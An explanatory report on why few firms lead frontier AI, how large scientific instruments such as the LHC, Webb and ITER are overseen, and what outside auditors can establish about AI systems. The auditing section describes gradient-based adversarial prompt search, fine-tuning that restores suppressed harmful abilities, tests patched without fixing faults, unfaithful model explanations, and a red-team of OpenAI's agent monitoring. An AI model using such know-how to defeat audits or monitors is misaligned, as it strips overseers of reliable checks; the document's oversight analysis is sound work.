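The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, a rubber seal called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer used this example in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) to introduce a model in which one badly done task can ruin everyone else's work.

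In the model, a product needs n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone whose work always takes 5 percent off its value. Expected output is

y = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of equipment, a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much extra equipment helps, and B is the output per worker with one unit of equipment and no mistakes. The important part is the middle, where the skills multiply. Suppose every task has to succeed, and compare a team that gets each task right 99 percent of the time with one that manages 99.9 percent:

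| Number of tasks | All succeed, at 99% each | All succeed, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The better team is barely ahead with 10 tasks, but it succeeds about two and a half times as often with 100 and about 90 times as often with 500. The difference in skill is the same in every row, but it matters far more in a complex product.

Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for poor work by hiring more people; for example, two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. A careful worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are careful too, because a mistake there would spoil more good work. These firms outbid others for careful workers, so skilled people end up working together. These firms also get more equipment, because they waste less of it, and take on products with more tasks.

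Frontier AI seems to fit this description. Altman said that GPT-4 was better than its predecessor because of hundreds of complicated things whose effects multiply, which is close to what the formula describes. Mistakes are also expensive. If the owner of Colossus 2 wrote off its $35.8 billion cost over four years, a wasted day would cost about $25 million. Some leading researchers also move between top companies. According to Turing Post, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic with two colleagues, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. But people change jobs for many reasons, and only months before Jumper left, Google had moved him to a team working on AI for coding.

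Nobody has counted the tasks in a training run, and the number would be partly arbitrary. Kremer points out that a waiter's work could be counted as one task done with a skill of 0.97 or as three tasks done with a skill of about 0.99 each.

The simple version of the model also leaves out the chance to catch mistakes. Kremer describes a variant that includes it, using Rembrandt's studio as an example. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. If a check catches nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them, a team with 99 percent skill does almost as well as one with 99.9 percent.

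AI developers make many such checks, for example by trying ideas on small models first, but these take computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing for research and experiments, not final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. Many of those experiments were probably searches for new ideas rather than checks. Still, a rich developer can buy some of the reliability that, in the model, comes from skill.

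More seriously, the model doesn't predict a small number of firms. Kremer's firms can repeat their production process as often as they like, and competition leaves them no profit, so the gains from skill go into wages. The model can explain why the best engineers would gather in the same companies. Explaining why there are about five such companies and not 50 also requires a shortage of those engineers or a large fixed cost.

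### Who owns the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI clusters. In this data, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. The leading machine in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, with more than 50 times Summit's performance and hardware worth about $7 billion.

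The performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold a year over this period, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance grows about eightfold in six years. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, conceals the names of Chinese clusters to protect its sources, so outsiders can't use the data to study concentration within China.

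Newer data show that a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which a high private share alone doesn't establish. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone held around 25 percent of all the computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it from chips Google had designed itself.

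The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best models. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips five leading developers were using in December 2025, converted to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
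| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. This weakens the argument that complexity keeps frontier AI in few hands, at least for hardware, because a developer can rent a cluster without knowing how to build one. Knowledge of how to build the largest clusters is still concentrated, but mostly in the cloud companies.

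### Fierce competition among a few

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found fierce competition among the leading companies in the market for large general-purpose models, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. The economies of scale arise because training is a fixed cost, and the economies of scope because one model can serve many products. If these economies are strong enough, the market becomes a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several could.

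Korinek and Vipra were concerned about two routes to market concentration. The market might tip, so that a leader's advantage would reinforce itself until rivals gave up. Developers might also integrate vertically by combining with chipmakers or with companies that sell products based on the models. Google already designs chips, trains models and sells products that use those models.

Their paper also contains evidence against concentration. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary on a wiki, highlights a newcomer that reached the top ranks in 17 months and pricing that resembles Bertrand competition, in which companies with similar products undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of serving one more request. Customers benefit, but such a price leaves nothing to pay for training. Weaker companies may run out of money first, so a price war could itself reduce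 the number of developers.

The market had not tipped by the fall of 2026, and the leaders had changed places within a year. SemiAnalysis (2026) called Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world when it came out in November 2025, but wrote in the summer of 2026 that the gap between Google DeepMind and its two main rivals had "widened dramatically". On September 30, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three labs. Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's index of AI ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

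Google owned more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025 but still fell behind. This may be partly because DeepMind gets only some of Google's chips. SemiAnalysis describes a fight over the chips between the Gemini developers and Google's cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

### Are giant clusters still necessary?

If developers no longer needed giant clusters, the fixed cost would fall and more organizations could compete. Lockwood, who worked on such clusters at Microsoft before moving to the data-storage company VAST, argued in May 2026 that the time for building them had passed.

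His main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models. After the success of GPT-4 in 2023, Microsoft spent billions of dollars on a much larger machine to train its successor. OpenAI released that model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, began to phase it out in April and shut it down in July. At launch it cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model, and few customers thought the improvement was worth the price. If GPT-4o ran on one server with eight GPUs and the profit margins were similar, each copy of GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 GPUs.

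Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Lockwood infers that the company trained it on an older, smaller cluster, because the two releases were close together and Microsoft had announced no second giant machine. The cheaper model impressed people much more. Lockwood concludes that developers now make progress mainly through better design, and that companies kept building giant clusters largely because they had already committed the money. Fairwater, for example, dates from 2023, when GPT-4 seemed to prove that bigger models were better.

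Lockwood also had data on a couple of dozen commercial training runs, which suggested that developers preferred to train medium-sized models for hours or days rather than enormous ones for months. Shorter runs spare engineers weeks of round-the-clock monitoring and waste less time when they fail.

Two other developments support this case. The methods spread because researchers change employers and companies publish much of what they learn. Meta, ByteDance and Google have each described how they keep large training runs going despite constant failures, and they report similar results. Developers can also split a training run across sites, so they don't need to put every accelerator in one place. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, and Google has done it since the first Gemini.

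Lockwood calls his account partly fact, partly extrapolation and "partly just editorialization", and the weakest part is probably his explanation of why construction continued. Past commitments might explain why Microsoft finished Fairwater, but not why the owner of Colossus 2 was adding a third building in late 2026, well over a year after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. His own data suggest that speed is a better reason. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take about three days on 100,000, and a company in a close race may pay a great deal to save that time.

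Google's recovery also counts against the broader claim that size no longer matters. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in July that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and more investment in the organization. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of research by AI, which might otherwise have explained the score.

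Google can train across several data centers, which supports Lockwood's narrower claim that a single giant cluster is no longer essential. But splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total computing it needs, and it requires coordinating distant machines. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to split more runs because the leading cluster of 2030 would otherwise need about 9 gigawatts in one place. So far, splitting runs has helped the largest companies get around limits on electricity supply more than it has helped small ones compete.

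### The cost of following

Reproducing an existing capability costs much less than reaching it first, although falling hardware prices contribute less to this than one might expect. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.3 times as much computing after a year, so copying the previous year's leading cluster would have cost about 24 percent less.

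Developers that follow the leaders save more by knowing which methods work. If most research computing goes to experiments, a developer that could skip them all would save more than half of its research computing. No developer can skip them all, because published accounts leave out details and every new cluster has its own faults. But just knowing that a method works spares a follower many failed experiments. A follower can also train its model partly on a better model's answers.

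Once a method is familiar, a leading developer needs only a small part of its computing capacity to repeat it. Epoch AI calculates that a company with the equivalent of one million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, the most advanced model in the world in 2023.

Open-weight models are the clearest evidence that other developers can follow the leaders. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by some months. An organization that can't afford to train a frontier model can use one that is slightly out of date. The fixed cost of training therefore doesn't keep an ability in a few hands for long if another developer is willing to pay it again and publish the weights.

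But a lag of several months can mean a large gap in ability when progress is fast. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released about seven months earlier, scored 30. The gap in ability would also widen if the leaders progressed faster and the lag stayed the same number of months.

This may be happening at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. If AI systems do more of the research, the company with the best ones could pull further ahead, though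 Google DeepMind's finding suggests that this isn't yet happening everywhere.

Followers also have to pay to run their models for users. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power to answer requests from about a billion users. A university that downloaded an equally good model for free could study it, but it couldn't serve nearly that many people.

### How much of this is complexity?

Comparing developers with similar resources but different results can help separate complexity from cost. At the end of 2025, Meta's frontier lab used about 84 percent as much computing power as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's best estimates, though the ranges overlap so much that Meta may have used more. SemiAnalysis counted Anthropic, but not Meta, among the three clear leaders at that time. Google slipped that winter despite its enormous resources. In both cases, something other than money made a difference.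 It may have been know-how, the accumulated effect of small mistakes, or ordinary bad management, which can also hurt a company with a simple product.

Kremer's model also predicts that the best teams will attract the most equipment, because they waste less of it. If so, a developer's computing power partly reflects its skill, and comparing spending with success will overstate the effect of spending.

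The Large Hadron Collider has far more purpose-built technology than a data center, and there is only one, but a public laboratory runs it and universities around the world take part. So complexity can keep the number of machines small without putting them under private control. The price of AI computing and companies' hope of earning the money back more easily explain the public sector's declining share.

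Fixed cost is therefore the main reason so few companies compete at the frontier. Complexity probably explains part of how those companies rank and part of the delay before a rich newcomer becomes competitive. That delay can be fairly short. The newcomer in Korinek and Vipra's paper needed 17 months, and Google returned to the top three about ten months after Gemini 3 Pro. Both could afford the hardware, whereas a university with equally good engineers but no cluster would never catch up.

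## How are large scientific instruments overseen, and would the same methods work for AI?

There are four main ways to check a large scientific instrument. Experts can review whether it is safe, a second team can repeat its measurements, an outside board can examine the project, and a regulator can decide whether work may continue. Most of these methods could be adapted to AI, but expert review works much less well without a tested theory of the machine, and the other three require access or legal powers.

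### Could the collider destroy the Earth?

In the best-known safety review of a scientific instrument, physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the planet. The main worry was that colliding protons might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and absorb it.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists' argument that colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN panel concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would be harmless because they would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer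 of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned more work.

The next report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied more on observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth throughout its history, and some collide with more energy than the collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that these collisions have already amounted to about 100,000 complete Large Hadron Collider research programs on the Earth and a billion on the Sun, without destroying either.

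This comparison is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

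*The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticizes the 2008 report for claiming to follow on from the 2003 report while falling back almost entirely on the cosmic-ray argument. This is a little unfair, because Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and used the astronomical evidence as a backup argument. This made the safety case stronger because it no longer depended on Hawking radiation alone.

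The criticism that the reviewers weren't independent is harder to answer. Four of the five worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the technical paper behind the report. The conclusions also became more confident at each stage. Johnson points out that the technical paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the report found "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the report "proof" that the collider was safe. John Ellis later described such reviews as a "foregone conclusion", although he thought people had a right to expect CERN to show that the safety arguments were valid.

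Johnson complains that almost everyone qualified to judge whether the collider was dangerous was connected to the project. He doesn't argue that it was dangerous. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes a related complaint about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier machine near New York. Theoretical physicists and administrators had decided how much risk was acceptable without involving the broader public or specialists in risk.

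### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even honest and independent reviewers can make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each.

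Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if it does. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

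These numbers are only an illustration, but Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that flaws are at least this common. One study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Longer arguments also have more chances for error. An important safety paper for the collider near New York needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

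The safety case for that collider turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the machine had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

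### Replies to the argument

When Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Mangano objected that the same one-in-a-thousand estimate could apply to everything, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that it was meant only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival, but could not name another one when a reporter asked. The paper gives a better answer, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. Physicists had at least proposed ways the collider might destroy the world.

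A mistake could also have made the calculated risk too high instead of too low. This is a good reply for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher.

Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, makes an objection that is harder to dismiss, although he was criticizing a different author. He distinguishes probabilities based on sound principles and real data, such as those for coin tosses, from probabilities based on unverifiable assumptions. He thinks it would be folly to act on the second kind. In the formula, the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is of the second kind, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea how large it is. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in a billion too, and the possibility of a flaw would make no difference.

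The formula shows that a single safety argument can't justify a tiny risk estimate unless there is some reason to think a flaw in the argument would probably be harmless. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found was harmless, but this is only one case. The formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

Adding arguments with different weaknesses can also reduce the chance that every argument fails. If three arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing and were completely independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Ord and colleagues credit the technical paper behind the 2008 report with combining several arguments in this way, though these weren't completely independent because the same two physicists wrote all of them. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate a danger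 while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively.

### Expert review of AI

AI reviewers have a different problem because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". A small chance of a flaw in the reasoning hardly matters if an expert already thinks the risk is 5 percent, but it matters a great deal if a developer claims to have shown that the risk is very low.

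Suppose a company calculates a one in 100,000 risk of disaster from its new model. Reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that the company's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of disaster is one in 100. The formula then gives a total risk of about one in 1,000, or 100 times the company's figure. I made these numbers up, but a 10 percent chance of a flaw seems more realistic for AI than the one in a thousand used for the collider, because the reviewers have much less evidence to go on.

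The collider's reviewers had a well-tested theory and evidence from billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. Martin and Halina make a similar point about the first atomic bombs in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, noting that the designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and frontier models have no natural equivalent whose history could be used as evidence of safety. A developer can point out that earlier models caused no catastrophe, but a new model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

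Frontier AI has the same shortage of disinterested experts that Johnson describes. Many of the people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that trained it, and often own shares in it. Johnson suggests that judges who can't settle a technical question should look at the circumstances of the safety argument, such as whether the people making it have careers at stake and how many judgment calls it requires. Someone reviewing an AI company's safety argument could do the same without understanding the model's weights.

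### Two detectors on one collider

ATLAS and CMS, the collider's two big general-purpose detectors, are at different points on the ring and are used to search for the same kinds of particle. Separate collaborations built them with different magnets and materials for measuring energy, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. On July 4, 2012, both teams announced they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. The ATLAS team measured its mass at about 126 gigaelectronvolts and the CMS team at about 125, and the two measurements agreed within their margins of error.

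A second detector is less useful for guarding against chance results. In December 2015 both teams reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 gigaelectronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the new particle might be. By August 2016 the teams had collected much more data, and the excess had disappeared from both teams' results. Neither had claimed a discovery, because the signals were too weak. An error in something the teams share, such as the theory they use to predict ordinary collisions, could also mislead them both.

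Competition among AI companies doesn't provide the same check as running both ATLAS and CMS, because the companies aren't measuring the same thing. CMS should find any particle that ATLAS finds, but one company's model may agree to help a criminal after another company's model has refused. And when two models give the same answer, they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

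Duplicating the tests would make more sense. Two teams could examine the same model separately, with different methods, and compare results only at the end. This should cost far less than training a second model, just as CMS cost far less than a second collider would have. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because both teams would need access to the same version of the model, and the company would have to keep that version unchanged while they worked.

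### The review board for the Webb telescope

In April 2018 NASA set up an independent board to examine the Webb telescope, which was late and over budget. Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive, led its ten members. They had two months, and they privately interviewed people at several levels of the project, promising not to attribute what they said.

The board's report (NASA, 2018) describes small mistakes with large consequences. Someone cleaned the propulsion valves with a solvent without asking the manufacturer whether it was suitable, and workers had to remove the valves and repair or replace them. A technician connected some test wiring incorrectly, which put too much voltage through several sensors. An inspector should have caught the error but took the technician's word that the wiring was right. Workers also didn't tighten some nuts far enough for them to lock, and loose parts turned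 up in the spacecraft after a test that exposed it to loud noise.

The board also found that bad news became milder as it moved up the organization. Monthly reports from the project were mostly consistent, but summaries for more senior managers could be read as playing down the problems. Some summaries used yellow for a "minor issue", although NASA's rules reserved it for problems that might compromise the project.

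The board recommended delaying the launch by 29 months, to March 2021. At the project's recent spending of $34.7 million a month, the delay would cost about $1 billion. NASA accepted the new date and the intent of every recommendation. Young later told Congress that NASA needed to carry out all 32 to give the telescope the best chance of success (Young (2018), *Statement By Thomas Young At Hearing on James Webb Space Telescope*).

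Of the four methods, this may be the easiest to copy. The board discovered a missed inspection without needing a complete theory of the telescope. An AI review board could ask similar questions, such as whether engineers' concerns about a model reached the executives who approved its release. It could also have investigated Claude's problems in 2025, which came from ordinary engineering mistakes in a workaround and software changes.

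However, NASA wanted the review, gave the board access and published the result. It could be open because no competitor was racing to launch the same telescope. A private company can choose a friendly board, limit what it sees or keep its report secret. The speed of AI development is also a problem. The telescope's design hardly changed during the two-month review, whereas an AI company might change its serving software many times and release a new model in that time. Young's board could only make recommendations, which was enough at NASA because the board and the agency both wanted the telescope to work, but an AI board might recommend a delay that would make the company lose its lead.

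### The regulator that stopped ITER

An outside authority can stop work at ITER. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building the reactor together, but their agreement requires the project to obey French nuclear safety law (ITER, 2026). In 2013 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, set several "hold points", stages of construction that ITER may not begin until it has shown that they are safe.

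One hold point comes before workers weld together the first sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction. Engineers consider this step irreversible. ITER applied for permission in February 2021, and the regulator had a year to decide. In January 2022 it refused to release the hold point. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, lists three concerns:

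- whether the concrete slab under the building could support the final weight in extreme conditions
- whether the calculations of radiation levels showed that people would be safe everywhere they might go
- whether robots could properly weld two sections of the vessel that didn't have exactly the right dimensions.

Perrier, who was ITER's head of safety, wrote that the decision had not delayed assembly so far. ITER was still allowed to put sections in place without welding them, and it lowered the first one in that May. But ASN reported that its inspections that year had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER handled some manufacturing faults. ITER then announced further defects. According to ASN, workers lifted the section out for repair in 2023, which would presumably have been much harder if they had already welded it to its neighbor.

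The hold point remains in force. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that six of the nine sections were in place by July 2026. ITER needs permission from the regulator, now called ASNR, before it can assemble them into a vessel, and it planned to apply during 2026.

The regulator has also adapted its rules to an unfamiliar machine. ITER can't yet prove that every later phase will be safe, because some of the necessary data will come from earlier phases. ASN considered a staged safety case appropriate for such an experimental project, but warned that ITER might finish one stage and then be unable to show that the next is safe. In April 2026 the regulator exempted the vacuum vessel from pressure rules derived from ordinary nuclear reactors, because electromagnetic forces put far more strain on it than pressure does (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based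 regulation*, 2026).

Hold points could work for AI, and private ownership would not prevent them. The same French regulator inspects an industrial irradiator in Marseille run by a company, Steris. The best place for a hold point is just before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, because people will make copies that the developer can't recall. Training can be undone, because engineers can stop a run and delete the result. Serving a model can be partly undone, since a company can withdraw the model but not the answers it has already given.

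Reviews would have to be much faster, though, because a developer might replace a model before a regulator finished a year-long examination. An AI regulator would also have no approved design to check a model's weights against, whereas inspectors at ITER could measure a section of the vessel and find that it didn't match its approved design. The regulator would have to set limits on the model's behavior instead, and testing behavior is less certain than measuring steel. A staged safety case would help, with a small group of users trying the model before everyone else. ASN's warning would apply here too, because a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a model would be under great pressure to find the next stage safe.

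### Machines that measure and machines that act

Telescopes and particle detectors measure things, so a fault in one usually produces a wrong measurement, which other scientists can correct before it does much harm. A frontier model answers questions, writes software and increasingly carries out tasks on its own, so a fault can affect people directly, before anyone has checked the output. Users may also ask it to do things that no reviewer thought of, whereas astronomers can use Webb only to observe the sky.

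This difference helps explain why the instruments have such different overseers. A failure of Webb would have wasted much money and scientific effort but injured few people, if any, so a board that could only give advice was reasonable. ITER will contain radioactive material that could harm workers and neighbors, so it has a regulator with the power to stop it. Frontier AI is more like ITER in this respect, so advice alone is probably not enough.

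The black-hole question is an awkward exception, because the possible harm was the greatest of all and CERN itself commissioned the reviews. That arrangement did no harm if the physicists were right, but it would be a poor precedent for AI, whose own developers don't claim that the risk is zero.

### Would a CERN for AI be easier to oversee?

Some people propose a public AI laboratory as a solution to the problem of private ownership. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted an international project that would share its results globally. In July 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion version. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) describes publicly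 funded and governed AI models as both an alternative and a complement to regulation.

Public ownership would make oversight easier in some ways. Governments could insist on access for inspectors as a condition of funding, and the laboratory would have no shareholders to please. It could publish the kind of report that NASA published about Webb. But it might still keep secrets, because some people could use a powerful model to do harm. Baldi, who proposed the "AI telescope", accepts that concerns about national security could lead to a purely American project instead of an international one.

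A public laboratory might not move more slowly, either. Baldi notes that it would compete directly with industry, unlike the collider or Webb, and argues that it would always have to act quickly. Its scientists would then face some of the same pressure to cut corners. They would also start with no better theory of how models work, although thousands of academics with access to a frontier model might develop one sooner.

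The laboratory's purpose probably matters more than its owner. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three kinds of laboratory: one that would train frontier models, one that would apply AI to public goods such as medical research, and one that would study how to understand and control AI. The third would be the easiest to oversee, because it could keep its models in-house and use them much as physicists use a detector. Baldi leaves open whether an AI telescope should offer its models to the public and charge for them to help cover its costs. If it did, it would have most of the oversight problems of a company.

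CERN's history also shows that a public laboratory can end up reviewing itself. If a CERN for AI hired a large share of the world's experts, independent reviewers could become harder to find. ITER's founding agreement offers a better model because it puts an international project under a national regulator that the project doesn't control. Even then, the regulator's authority would cover only the public laboratory. Private companies would still train their own models, and the laboratory could help oversee those only if the companies let its scientists test them or the law required it.

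## What can an outside auditor establish?

An outside auditor can establish some facts about a frontier AI system fairly firmly, such as whether the company followed its own procedure before releasing a model. Showing that the model will never do something dangerous is much harder. Some of the difficulty arises because the auditor lacks access that the company could grant, but some would remain even if the auditor could see everything.

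### From published documents to company records

An auditor can read a company's published documents to learn what it has promised and to look for contradictions, but can't tell from them whether the company kept its promises. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

An auditor who can also question the model, but sees only its inputs and outputs, has what researchers call black-box access. This is enough to prove that a fault exists, since one dangerous answer shows that the model can give one. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is a poor way to prove that a fault doesn't exist. Auditors can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones matter. If a separate filter blocks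 a harmful answer, the test reveals little about the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much either, because the explanation often doesn't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

Black-box tests are valuable because they show how the system behaves, whereas an analysis of the weights is useful only if someone can work out from it what the model will do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and adds that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

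With access to the weights, an auditor can search for faults more systematically. One method uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A program can use them to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The prompt may look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of it. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were found by running this kind of search on an open model.

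The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Safety training may only suppress a harmful ability, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can sometimes bring it back. Fine-tuning can therefore help the auditor find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the weights.

Access to a model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. With white-box access, which includes the weights and internal activity, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users'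 politics. These methods are imperfect, however, and the weights remain the least understood layer of the system.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. They also point out that employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire, may be a bigger risk than auditors.

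An auditor can use the software and logs around the model to check whether the version they tested is the one customers use. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company didn't mention, and the training data can show where a fault came from. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that outside researchers with three weeks of deep access at OpenAI found gaps in the company's internal monitoring.

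Finally, auditors can examine the company's procedures by reading its decision records and interviewing its staff, much as the Webb review board did at NASA. They can then establish whether the company followed its own rules and whether bad test results reached anyone who could delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that if a company withholds information without a good reason, auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion, which is established practice in financial auditing.

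### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose four assurance levels to show readers how far they can trust an audit. The costs are their very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | A finding it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box tests of one system, some internal documents | Testers found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment |
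| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, all relevant records | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the hardware or the monitoring |
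| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests that destroy sample chips | The company obeyed an agreed restriction, even if it had tried to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

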